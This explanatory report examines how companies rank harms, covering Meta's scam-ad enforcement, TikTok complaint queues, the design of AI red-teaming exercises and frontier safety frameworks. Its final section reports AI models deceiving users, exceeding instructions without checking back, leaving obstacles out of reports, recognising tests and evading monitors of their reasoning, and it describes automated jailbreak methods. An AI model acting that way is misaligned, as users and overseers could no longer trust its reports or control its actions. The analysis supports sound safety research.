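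Other cases continue. In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads, according to *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026). Meta called the suit unfounded and said the suit ignored most of its work against scams. When the Consumer Federation of America sued in Washington, Meta argued in its *Defendant's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that it had never promised perfection and tells users that its review may miss violations. Meta accepted the group's factual allegations as true only for the purposes of the motion, so a ruling on the motion would not settle whether they are true.

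### Extra review for some accounts

A company can also apply the same threshold to everybody but make exceptions for some cases that cross it. Meta has done this since 2013 with a system it now calls cross-check. When its software or a reviewer flags a post for removal, cross-check can send the post for another human review before Meta takes it down.

Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes two routes to this review. The first is a set of lists that covered about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages and groups, in October 2021. They include politicians, journalists, human rights defenders, well-known publishers and "advertisers of high value", whom Meta lists partly to protect revenue. Until September 2020, most employees could add a name. The second route is a ranking that Meta was extending to everyone's posts. It is based on the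 sensitivity of the topic, the severity of the penalty, the probability that removal would be a mistake, how many people will probably see the post, and the sensitivity of the account. Account sensitivity depends largely on the same lists, so a post's ranking still depends partly on who posted it.

Meta defends extra review as a way to prevent its most serious mistakes. It applies the same rules to everyone and removes a post if reviewers confirm a violation. A journalist in a war zone may post violent images for good reason, and groups who want to silence a dissident may file false reports in bulk. The journalist's and the dissident's posts both deserve a second look, and a system without one would hurt people with much less power than Meta's advertisers. Meta also does only several thousand of these reviews a day, while it flags millions of posts.

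Wide reach does little to justify a higher threshold for removing a post. If a million people would see the post, wrongly removing it deprives all of them of something, and wrongly leaving it up exposes all of them to harm. Multiplying both W and M by a million leaves the threshold, W / (W + M), unchanged. A large audience is as good a reason to decide quickly as to decide carefully. In Meta's ordinary review queue, wide reach brings a post to a reviewer sooner, but in cross-check it can help keep a violating post up for longer.

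The Reuters stories on the Pulitzer Prizes site describe a similar exception for advertising, with much worse results. Meta sells most of its ads in China through 11 large agencies. When its systems flagged an ad from one of them, Meta left the ad running until a person reviewed it, but that review could take days or never happen. Staff noted that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

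In May 2025, Meta employees examined 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had brought in $28 million in a month from ads that broke the company's rules. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with this protection. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled the accounts. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts worth $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total, but first wanted to check that the staff responsible for ad growth wouldn't object. Meta told Reuters that these numbers were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

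As an alternative, the former Facebook executive Rob Leathern suggests dropping agencies whose violation rates stay above a set level (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). This would apply a threshold to agencies instead of single ads and give agencies a reason to screen their customers.

### Politicians' complaints at TikTok

Political pressure can affect a queue even if no revenue is directly at stake. In March 2026, the BBC published an investigation, which MyJoyOnline reprinted, based partly on several months of conversations with a member of TikTok's trust and safety team whom it calls Nick. He showed a reporter an internal dashboard of the complaints his team was handling and the priority of each.

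In one case, someone had mocked a political figure by comparing them to a chicken. TikTok ranked that case above a complaint from a 17-year-old in France about bullying and impersonation, and above one from a 16-year-old in Iraq who said an account was sharing sexualised images presented as pictures of her. Some posts that encouraged people to join terrorist groups or commit crimes weren't in the top category either. Nick said that when his team asked to put young people's cases ahead of political ones, managers told them to keep to the ranking. He believes TikTok wanted good relations with politicians and governments to avoid regulation or a ban.

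TikTok called the whistleblowers' claims fabricated and denied that it puts political content ahead of young people's safety. It said that Nick's team is one of several that review complaints, that dedicated teams handle child safety cases in a parallel system, and that having specialists for some issues doesn't lower the priority of child safety cases.

The dashboard is good evidence that the ranking Nick described existed, at least for some cases. Sexualised images of a 16-year-old are worse than a joke about a chicken by any ordinary standard. But a few examples from one team can't show how TikTok treats children's cases overall. If another team had already taken up the Iraqi girl's complaint, its low priority on Nick's dashboard might have done no harm. TikTok could support its answer by publishing how long each kind of complaint waits across all its teams.

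The evidence about motive is even weaker. Nick's explanation is plausible, given how many governments have threatened to restrict TikTok, but it is his own interpretation. A legal deadline for answering officials could also put politicians first, in which case the ranking would partly reflect the choices of the people who wrote the law.

### A bad motive or a budget limit

Every safety team blocks some honest customers by mistake, and a company can reasonably cap how much legitimate business it is willing to lose. A limit on lost revenue therefore doesn't prove that anyone at Meta wanted people to be defrauded. But the manager pointed out that the 0.15% limit covered revenue from scam ads as well as from harmless ads that Meta had blocked by mistake. A limit meant only to protect honest advertisers would exclude revenue from scam ads.

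If Meta's scores were accurate, at least 19 of every 20 advertisers it banned at the 95% threshold were fraudsters. Most of the revenue at stake in those bans therefore came from fraud, unless the honest advertisers spent much more. Meta might answer that it couldn't tell fraudulent from honest revenue at the time, but its limit on lost revenue still treated losing scammers' money as a cost, even if everyone who applied the limit disliked scams.

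Staffing budgets raise the same problem. Former Meta employees told the BBC that the company funded 700 people to expand Reels, its short-video product, while refusing its safety teams two child-protection specialists and ten people to work on elections. An outsider can't conclude from those numbers alone that the refusals were wrong, since the safety teams may already have been large. But a company that could pay for 700 people could probably have afforded 12 more. Meta denies the whistleblowers' claims and says it has invested heavily in safety.

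China offers a better test because enforcement there changed while the problem stayed much the same. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese ad revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Then, after what one document called an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause and later disbanded it. By the middle of 2025, the share was back to about 16%. The team's earlier results mean that a lack of technical ability doesn't explain the reversal. Stone says the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. Reuters couldn't establish exactly what Zuckerberg did. Judging by these figures, Meta probably chose to accept more fraud from China, but we can't tell from them whether it did so for the money or to move staff to worse harms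 elsewhere.

Leaked documents are generally better evidence of what a company knew than of why it acted. The leaker chooses which documents to release, and an employee who wants a bigger budget may exaggerate the problem. A message that gives the reason for a decision, like the one about the Chinese agencies, is stronger evidence than an estimate on a slide, although it is still one employee's explanation of one decision. The case against Meta is fairly strong because documents from several departments over four years support the same conclusion, while the case against TikTok relies much more on one person.

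None of this is evidence about vendors of security tools. They earn money from the people they protect, whereas Meta also earned it from people it was supposed to stop. A vendor may be tempted in other ways, such as to rate flaws as more severe than they are so that its product looks useful. NIST's unsupported warning about biased severity scores is not comparable to a record of decisions, but a vendor's own files linking a threshold or severity rating to sales would be.

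## Deciding which harms red-teamers look for

AI developers look for failures in their models partly by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model behave badly. Red-teamers can't test for every harm, so whoever plans the search has to choose which ones to look for. A company can choose badly even if revenue doesn't influence the choice.

### How an exercise is set up

The organiser usually starts with a list of harms, such as hate speech or help with weapons, and gives the red-teamers instructions on what to try. The red-teamers can be people or another AI model. They write attacks, which are messages meant to draw out a harmful answer. A judge, which can also be a person or a model, decides which answers count as failures. The organiser also limits the time or the number of attacks.

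Organisers often report the results as a rate:

Attack success rate = attacks the judge counts as successful / attacks tried

If red-teamers never try to produce a certain harm, they can't calculate how often the system produces it. A report that lists only failures will show none of that kind, and a reader could easily think the system was tested for the harm and passed. Nobody can rank the harm later, either, because it never enters the triage queue.

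Red-teamers can also miss a harm that is on their list if too little of the testing budget goes to it. Suppose 1% of attacks on a chatbot would produce dangerous dieting advice. If red-teamers make 200 independent attempts, their chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. With 20 attempts, it is 18%.

### What instructions change

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 that used people and 190 that used automation. They found that the instructions vary on thirteen dimensions.

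| Dimension | Range in practice |
|---|---|
| Domain specificity | Any bad behaviour, or one named area such as medicine |
| Length | One line to several hundred words |
| Examples | None, suggested topics, or complete sample attacks |
| Definitions of harm | None, or many categories with criteria for each |
| Expertise | No requirement, or licensed professionals |
| Target | A simple chatbot, or an AI agent that can take actions |
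| Rules of conduct | Strict limits, or orders to ignore ethics |
| Role | Attacking only, or separate attacking, judging and reporting roles |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no verdict afterwards, or a score that guides the next attack |
| Format of results | Free text, or a fixed template |
| Resources | Thirty minutes to two weeks, or a set number of attempts |
| Timing | Everyone together, or each person separately |
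| Incentives | Pay, prizes or appeals to safety for people, and reward signals for AI |

Anthropic told red-teamers to make an assistant behave badly and suggested some topics, but did not define harm. Meta listed hate speech, personal attacks and profanity, and defined each one. The Korean university KAIST asked red-teamers to look for stereotypes about South Korea's provincial universities, which someone writing a list in another country would almost certainly leave out.

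Some organisations publish the full instructions they give red-teamers, while others withhold them to prevent misuse or mention red-teaming without describing the instructions. Without the instructions, an outsider can't tell whether a harm is missing from a report because red-teamers tried and failed to elicit it or because nobody tried.

Feffer and colleagues then tested how much the instructions matter. They took five sets that organisations had written for people. Three were those from Anthropic, Meta and KAIST, and the others came from the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three types of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions:

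- Autonomy harm is the loss of people's control over their decisions, identity or work. (It does not mean an AI system acting on its own.) The narrower category was misuse of intellectual property, and the specific example was copying a long passage from a novel.
- Physical harm narrowed to loss of life, and then to instructions for making a particular poison.
- Psychological harm narrowed to self-harm, and then to one method of it.

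One model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them. The researchers ran these against five models that anyone can download, making 22,500 attacks in total, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each answer from 1 to 10, and an attack counted as successful if the score was 6 or more.

| Detail in the instructions | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological | All |
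|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad type of harm | 19.2% | 14.6% | 20.7% | 18.3% |
| Narrower category | 18.9% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| Specific example | 15.3% | 12.5% | 22.7% | 17.3% |

For autonomy and physical harm, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more detailed. On GLM-5.2, the largest model tested, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% to about 5% once the instructions specified more than the broad type of harm. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a narrow target leaves the attacker fewer ideas to explore, and that naming a notorious danger triggers refusals. For psychological harm, however, the specific example worked best. The researchers tried only one narrower category and one specific example for each type, so the pattern may partly reflect those choices, since getting a model to copy a novel is a very different task from getting it to take over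 someone's decisions.

Medium-length instructions succeeded 14.9% of the time, less often than short ones (18.0%) or long ones (19.2%). After adjusting for the type of harm, template and target model, the researchers found that short instructions did best. For physical harm, however, success rose steadily with instruction length, from 10.9% to 15.7%.

Instructions with examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Examples nearly doubled the success rate for autonomy harm (25.3% against 12.9%) but made little difference for psychological harm (20.7% against 19.1%). Instructions that included a definition of harm succeeded less often than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%), though the difference was almost zero for physical harm.

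The evidence on length, examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence on detail, because the researchers did not vary these features separately. Only the Anthropic and UK templates had examples, and only the Meta and UK templates had definitions. If each template yielded about the same number of usable attacks, the averages imply that versions of Anthropic's template succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than versions of Meta's. That is a large gap between instructions that companies have used, but it could be due to the examples, the definitions or something else, such as Meta's request to keep messages short.

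On average, changing the type of harm changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model changed them by about 1.31. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model under test. This holds for the five downloadable models, which were about equally easy to attack. When the researchers added a leading proprietary model with much stronger defences, the factor for changing the target model rose to about 5.7. Some of the difference between harms is also what a test should detect, since a model may resist requests about poison better than requests for copyrighted text.

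The researchers report that their main findings held when the proprietary model was the attacker or the target. With the stronger attacker, though, the effects of examples and definitions were statistically significant only after the researchers stopped adjusting for the template. Against the proprietary target alone, length had no significant effect.

The experiment, which had no human participants, is good evidence that instructions change how often attacks succeed, at least when an AI model follows them. Feffer and colleagues also argue that coverage, the range of harms an exercise can reveal, is a design decision. Their experiment does not test this directly, because they measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different harms the attacks revealed. The argument is still convincing, because a team that looks only for harms involving poison and self-harm is unlikely to find bad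 advice about disability benefits.

### Who chooses the harms

Many red-teamers start from someone else's list of harms. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people in eight countries who create or reuse datasets of attacks. Ten reused existing datasets and usually adopted the definitions of harm that came with them. Some picked a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which makes results easier to compare but also repeats the dataset's omissions.

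Red-teamers also used their own judgment to choose harms. One interviewee selected mostly requests for illegal suggestions, which he considered "most important and most straightforward", and included fewer requests for fake news about celebrities. He had therefore ranked the harms before running any attacks, partly by how easy they were to identify. A team that studied stigmas asked people for suggestions and kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

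Nineteen of the 22 interviewees tested only single messages, so they would miss harms that build up over a long conversation, such as a lonely teenager's growing dependence on a companion chatbot. The interviewees tended to assess risk for a generic population and rarely asked who in particular might get hurt. None had worked with experts outside computer science on red-teaming.

Most of these interviewees were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the study is better evidence about research than about companies. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) conducted 17 interviews in China, mainly with people at technology companies and universities, which brought them closer to commercial practice. Eleven interviewees said that red-teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, a serious finding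 can mean expensive changes and a late launch.

One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another worked on a weather prediction product and found a way to pause the sensors that fed its AI system. Managers at first liked the team's fabricated disaster reports and considered using them for promotion, but later angrily ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders couldn't fix the weakness because it was in the system's architecture. In both cases, superiors discouraged findings that would be hard to act on. Neither study measures how often teams drop a type of harm because of a deadline, which would be hard to learn from interviews.

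Government concerns can directly enter the list of harms that red-teamers look for. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive keywords, compiled by state agencies and firms that monitor public opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four people divided up a keyword list and discussed only the words on it. This kind of testing can miss a cruel or dangerous answer that contains none of the listed words.

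Regulation affects how hard companies look for harms as well as which harms they look for. An engineer at an online shopping company told Ren and colleagues that the company did not want to be the least compliant on AI safety but would "aim to be the second least", since regulators were unlikely to single it out. One remark can't establish how common this attitude is, but it shows how a rule that punishes only the worst offenders could leave other companies with little reason to look beyond the official list.

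### When a model is the judge

In automated red-teaming, the judge can influence the search as well as grade the results. In PAIR, the method Feffer and colleagues used, an attacking model writes a message, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. The attacking model uses the score to revise its message and tries again, for up to 20 queries in the original version. It is in effect trying to maximise its score on the judge's criteria.

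In the experiment, the judge considered how clear, detailed and accurate an answer was. It reserved the top score for answers that fully broke ethical, legal or safety guidelines and completely carried out the task. Its instructions did not cover how many people an answer could hurt or how badly. A thorough answer about petty fraud could therefore score higher than a vague but partly useful one about a poison.

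A judge may also detect some harms better than others. Suppose a model fails on 20% of attacks seeking violent threats and 20% of those seeking subtly demeaning advice for disabled job applicants. If the judge detects 90% of the threats but only 30% of the demeaning advice, the reported failure rates will be 18% and 6%. An attacking model that is free to choose its topics will then learn to concentrate on threats.

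Sometimes the attacking model has no written list of harms and learns what to look for from a dataset or a classifier's scores. The people who built the dataset or classifier have then chosen the harms, perhaps years earlier and for another purpose. One researcher interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool to search real conversations for attacks, then kept only those whose answers a second tool, Llama Guard, classed as harmful. Any harm that either tool failed to recognise would have been missing from the dataset.

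Most of the interviewees trusted human judges more, but people can't read everything. One interviewee had run a competition with more than two million chats. Eight used some human evaluation, often by students or colleagues, and most had no particular criteria for choosing the evaluators. One described his evaluators as well educated, with graduate degrees and good English. Such people may judge many harms reliably but still miss an insult that a teenager or a speaker of another dialect would notice.

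### Asking the people affected

Some researchers have let the people at risk help decide which harms to look for. For *DisaBench* (2026), a set of tests for harms to disabled people, professional red-teamers worked with people who had disabilities affecting movement, sight, mental health or neurodevelopment. The project included five workshops with more than 100 disabled people. Its organisers drew categories of harm from the testing rather than from an existing list, because the professionals had already met failures that such lists did not cover. They kept a category only if it appeared in real model outputs and mattered to the community. These requirements are sensible, but the first excludes any harm that the testers did not manage to provoke.

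Red-teamers can also learn which harms to look for from complaints. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) draws a list of harms from Reddit posts, and finds detailed, everyday problems that expert lists often overlook or fold into broader categories. More than 70% of the posts concern harm to the person writing. People seldom post about environmental damage or the concentration of power, which are hard to trace to a particular AI product. A developer that relied only on complaints would probably neglect those harms, so it makes sense to use both complaints and expert lists.

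Public red-teaming lets outsiders help look for harms. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe three exercises that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, where several of them work, ran with government partners in late 2024. The first, with the US standards institute NIST, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to get AI systems to give harmful food advice, make mistakes in travel plans or reveal the endings of films and television programmes. The 30 highest scorers could join the second exercise, at a security conference, where they tested office software from four companies for six categories of risk. They also assessed whether the NIST framework behind those categories was useful. The third exercise, with a Singapore government agency, looked for bias across nine countries and languages.

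Kennedy and colleagues conclude that this approach can produce meaningful results and that most countries developing AI could use it. They report that the Singapore exercise provided data for new tests and identified problems that the government is now pursuing. But they give no figures for the failures participants found in any of the three exercises, and they don't compare participants with a company's own team on the same models. Their paper is therefore good evidence that public exercises are feasible, but not that the public finds harms developers miss.

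The organisers also kept control of the list, and few members of the public would have put film spoilers near the top of it. Selecting the highest scorers for the second event was a sensible way to find security flaws, but it favoured people who are good at breaking models over people the models are likely to hurt. *DisaBench* is smaller and covers one community, but it gave its participants more influence over what counted as harm.

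### Should catastrophic harms come first?

A developer with limited time might reasonably spend most of it on harms that could kill very large numbers of people, such as help with biological weapons. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, called for making the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority. Catastrophes are also impossible to remedy, so the United Nations rule for companies would put them first. A developer can correct rude or biased answers after release when people complain, but correcting a model after it has contributed to an epidemic may be too late. Testing for catastrophic harms also requires scarce experts. One of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees pointed out that it takes a professional to judge whether a model's answer about making poison gas is accurate.

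Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object to testing models for isolated flaws while ignoring how people will use them. They want red teams to start by asking whether a project needs AI at all, and to keep working until the company retires the system. Their objection counts against putting catastrophes first if the developer only checks whether its model answers dangerous questions. It isn't really an argument against the policy in general, since a catastrophe could also come from the way people use a model.

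The size of a harm is also a poor guide to how much good further searching would do. Suppose a catastrophic risk has an expected harm of 100,000 units, and experts have studied it for years. Another 100 hours of red-teaming might prevent 0.1% of that harm, or 100 units. An everyday harm might total only 2,000 units, but if nobody has looked for it, the same 100 hours might prevent 20%, or 400 units. The everyday harm should get the next 100 hours, even though the catastrophe is 50 times as large.

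There is a little evidence that developers have already put more work into physical dangers. Physical harm was the hardest of the three types to elicit in the instruction experiment, which Feffer and colleagues think is consistent with safety training that concentrates on physical harm. But estimates of catastrophic risk are very uncertain. If the true risk in the example were ten times the estimate, the next 100 hours would prevent 1,000 units of catastrophic harm, and work on the catastrophic risk would again take priority.

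Given this uncertainty, a developer could sensibly put most of its experts' time into catastrophic harms and reserve part of the budget for harms that experts have not listed. Looking for these unlisted harms need not be expensive. KAIST paid participants $38 each to look for stereotypes they knew from experience, while the security professionals who worked under the Gray Swan instructions got $2,000 for ten hours.

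## Deciding which model failures must be fixed before release

Developers release every large AI model with failures they already know about. They hold back a release for a few findings until they have dealt with them. They mitigate others, for instance by filtering answers or monitoring accounts, and accept the rest, sometimes after describing them in a system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests. The published rules for deciding which failures get which treatment cover only a few kinds of harm.

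### What the written rules cover

The rules are in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks, which twelve companies published after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Most of their thresholds concern what a model can do, not how often it misbehaves. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company promises to add safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has thresholds in three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if the danger passes all five of these tests:

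- plausible: someone can identify a way for the capability to lead to severe harm
- measurable: a test exists, or someone could build one, that tracks the danger closely
- severe: the harm could be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage
- novel: people could not already do the same thing without advanced AI
- immediate or irreversible: the harm strikes at once, or nobody can remedy it

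Under the United Nations rule for companies, severity alone can put a harm first. OpenAI sets a threshold only for harms that are severe, are either fast or irreversible, and meet three other conditions. A companion chatbot that slowly made ten million people lonelier would get no threshold, because the harm is gradual and OpenAI's definition of severity counts only deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. OpenAI also requires a danger to be measurable, which excludes any danger that nobody can yet test for. It lists some of these dangers separately as "Research Categories", but sets no thresholds for them.

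A short list is defensible, because a company that could halt a release over any of fifty harms would probably never halt one. But OpenAI wrote the five tests that determine which harms can delay a product's release.

Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical rating.

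In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its coming model, Astra. It expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first of its kind. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month as GPT-6 Astra, with extra safeguards.

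Even a Critical rating, the highest, doesn't stop a release if OpenAI considers the safeguards good enough. An advisory group of its staff makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. If OpenAI worked out the safeguards for Critical models only when it had one to sell, it had a reason to choose safeguards it could put in place quickly. The August pause suggests that it didn't approve the model automatically.

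Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar lists of risks. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had formal thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automating AI research. The company also monitored hacking abilities, but had no formal threshold for them. Its chief executive and a designated officer made the release decision. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had thresholds for weapons, hacking and AI research, and the company added one for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

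None of these lists has a threshold for harassment, discrimination or bad advice about benefits. The companies test for some of these problems and publish the results, but the frameworks don't set a failure rate that would be too high for release.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and autonomy. The concern was that a model might be persuasive enough to swing an election or run a propaganda campaign. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

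OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its new criteria. It said it would forbid political manipulation in its rules for models and users, and investigate misuse after release. It also argued that much of the problem needed society-wide solutions.

Fortune (2025) found experts divided over OpenAI's changes. Some praised the company for publishing clearer risk categories and paying more attention to models that might copy themselves or evade safeguards. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake to downgrade the risk of persuasion when models were becoming more persuasive. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, objected to the company ending its requirement to test versions of a model that had received further training.

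Part of OpenAI's case is sound. An influence campaign needs accounts and an audience, so OpenAI has some chance of catching it in progress, and no laboratory test can show how voters will respond. But monitoring works best against organised campaigns, and would probably do much less for a user whom a chatbot gradually talks into a bad investment, since no third party is running the scheme and a ban on political manipulation doesn't apply.

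The severity test also did much to determine which failures had to be fixed before release. A stolen election could fail the test, however bad most people would consider it, because it need not kill anyone and its cost in dollars is very hard to estimate. A country also can't easily rerun an election once the manipulation is discovered, so the harm ought to count as irreversible.

Google DeepMind added manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The two companies build similar products and can read the same research, so the evidence alone can hardly explain why they made opposite decisions. Google's threshold still requires harm on a severe scale, so it may not cover the investor either.

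Legal requirements in California and the European Union have since led OpenAI to assess harmful manipulation again. In May 2026, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets them (OpenAI, 2026). This framework also covers loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons. However, OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, and it has not restored manipulation to the tracked categories there.

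The same revision changed the rule for releases. OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk with its safeguards in place. It now allows itself to release models with High capabilities if the safeguards are sufficient. A dangerous but well-guarded model could have passed under the old rule too, so the retreat is smaller than it sounds. But the old rule did at least specify how much remaining risk was too much.

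### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) graded all twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

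| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best of every peer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 39% |
| Treating them | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Two of the weak points bear directly on whose risks come first. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet, because they concentrate on set categories such as weapons and hacking. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which means stating the most risk it will accept as a probability and a severity. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a condition that anyone could check.

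If a company stated its tolerance for each harm, outsiders could compare how much weight it gives them. If it accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and a 1 in 100 chance per year of one that kills ten, it would be accepting 0.1 expected deaths a year in both cases and giving each death the same weight. If it accepted only a 1 in 1,000 chance of the smaller accident, it would be giving each of those deaths ten times the weight. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that states no tolerance still has one, but it is hidden in the choice of safeguards.

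Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do, and they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic controls a third of its risks. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and their benchmark came from an earlier paper that proposed its own ideal framework. The finding about tolerances is more reliable than the totals because it doesn't depend on how anybody weighted the 65 criteria, and readers can check it against the quotations the study gives for each score.

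Companies also keep considerable discretion. Most say they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final say. Several judge their risks relative to competitors' risks. OpenAI, for example, may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it will not raise overall risk much. One company doing this may do little harm, but if all of them do, each can cite the others to justify lowering its own standards.

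California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. The fines give developers some reason to keep the promises in those frameworks, but they also give cautious company lawyers a reason to make the promises fewer or vaguer.

At least two of the frameworks have changed since the study. OpenAI added its legal document in May 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, so the top score in the study belongs to the earlier version. The new policy drops Anthropic's promise to hold back a model whenever it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. Stelling and colleagues had already found cases where companies weakened a commitment without a clear justification. Anthropic did justify its change, on the ground that stopping alone made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

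### One model shelved, the next released

OpenAI's releases in the autumn of 2026 offer a rare chance to compare the rules with real decisions. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking back. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

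Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. They took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding product, that substantially reduced these omissions.

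*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes other problems that OpenAI disclosed in the system card. Together with the earlier releases, these disclosures show how the company sorted the problems it knew about.

| What OpenAI found | Model | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Critical hacking ability | GPT-6 Astra | Added safeguards and released it |
| High levels of deception, and going beyond instructions | GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved it |
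| Weaker resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Adjusted what they refuse and released them |
| Leaving known obstacles out of reports | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Added instructions in Codex and released them |
| More signs of knowing when it is in a test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Disclosed this and released it |
| Better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, in some tests | GPT-6.2 Astra | Disclosed this and released it |

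OpenAI shelved the model that deceived people and released the one with the top danger rating. This makes some sense, because a company can block suspicious accounts and filter requests for attack code, but it is much harder to safeguard a model whose own reports can't be trusted. OpenAI did try to guard against such behaviour in GPT-6 Astra. It says it monitors every external task in which that model uses tools, and that this takes significant computing power.

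The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff can stop a product. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported in August that the company was preparing for an expected stock listing, an awkward time to cancel a product. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so it still had a new flagship to sell.

It is weaker evidence about whom the company protects, because an assistant that lies to its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and the people it hurts first are paying customers. The company therefore had both safety and commercial reasons to act. A harder case would be a model that customers liked but that hurt other people, such as the targets of a fraud it helped write.

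Leaving out an obstacle is arguably a form of deception too, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the problem under "Blocker Deception". OpenAI's early October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), included a test with that name before GPT-6.2 came out. So the company knew what to look for, found more of it in two tests, and still released the models.

OpenAI may have had a good reason to shelve GPT-6.1 but not GPT-6.2. Failing to mention a missing file is usually less serious than actively misleading a researcher, and GPT-6.2 may have been far more honest overall. But OpenAI mainly compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model it had released. An outsider can't tell from that comparison how far GPT-6.1 fell short of the standard for release, or whether the standard was the same in November.

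The choice of product also determined which users got the fix for the omissions. A programmer who uses Codex gets the extra instructions, but an accountant who asks the same model elsewhere to add up twelve invoices, one of which won't open, may get a total for eleven and no warning. Programmers may well have been the right people to help first, since unreported obstacles in code can affect everyone who later uses the software.

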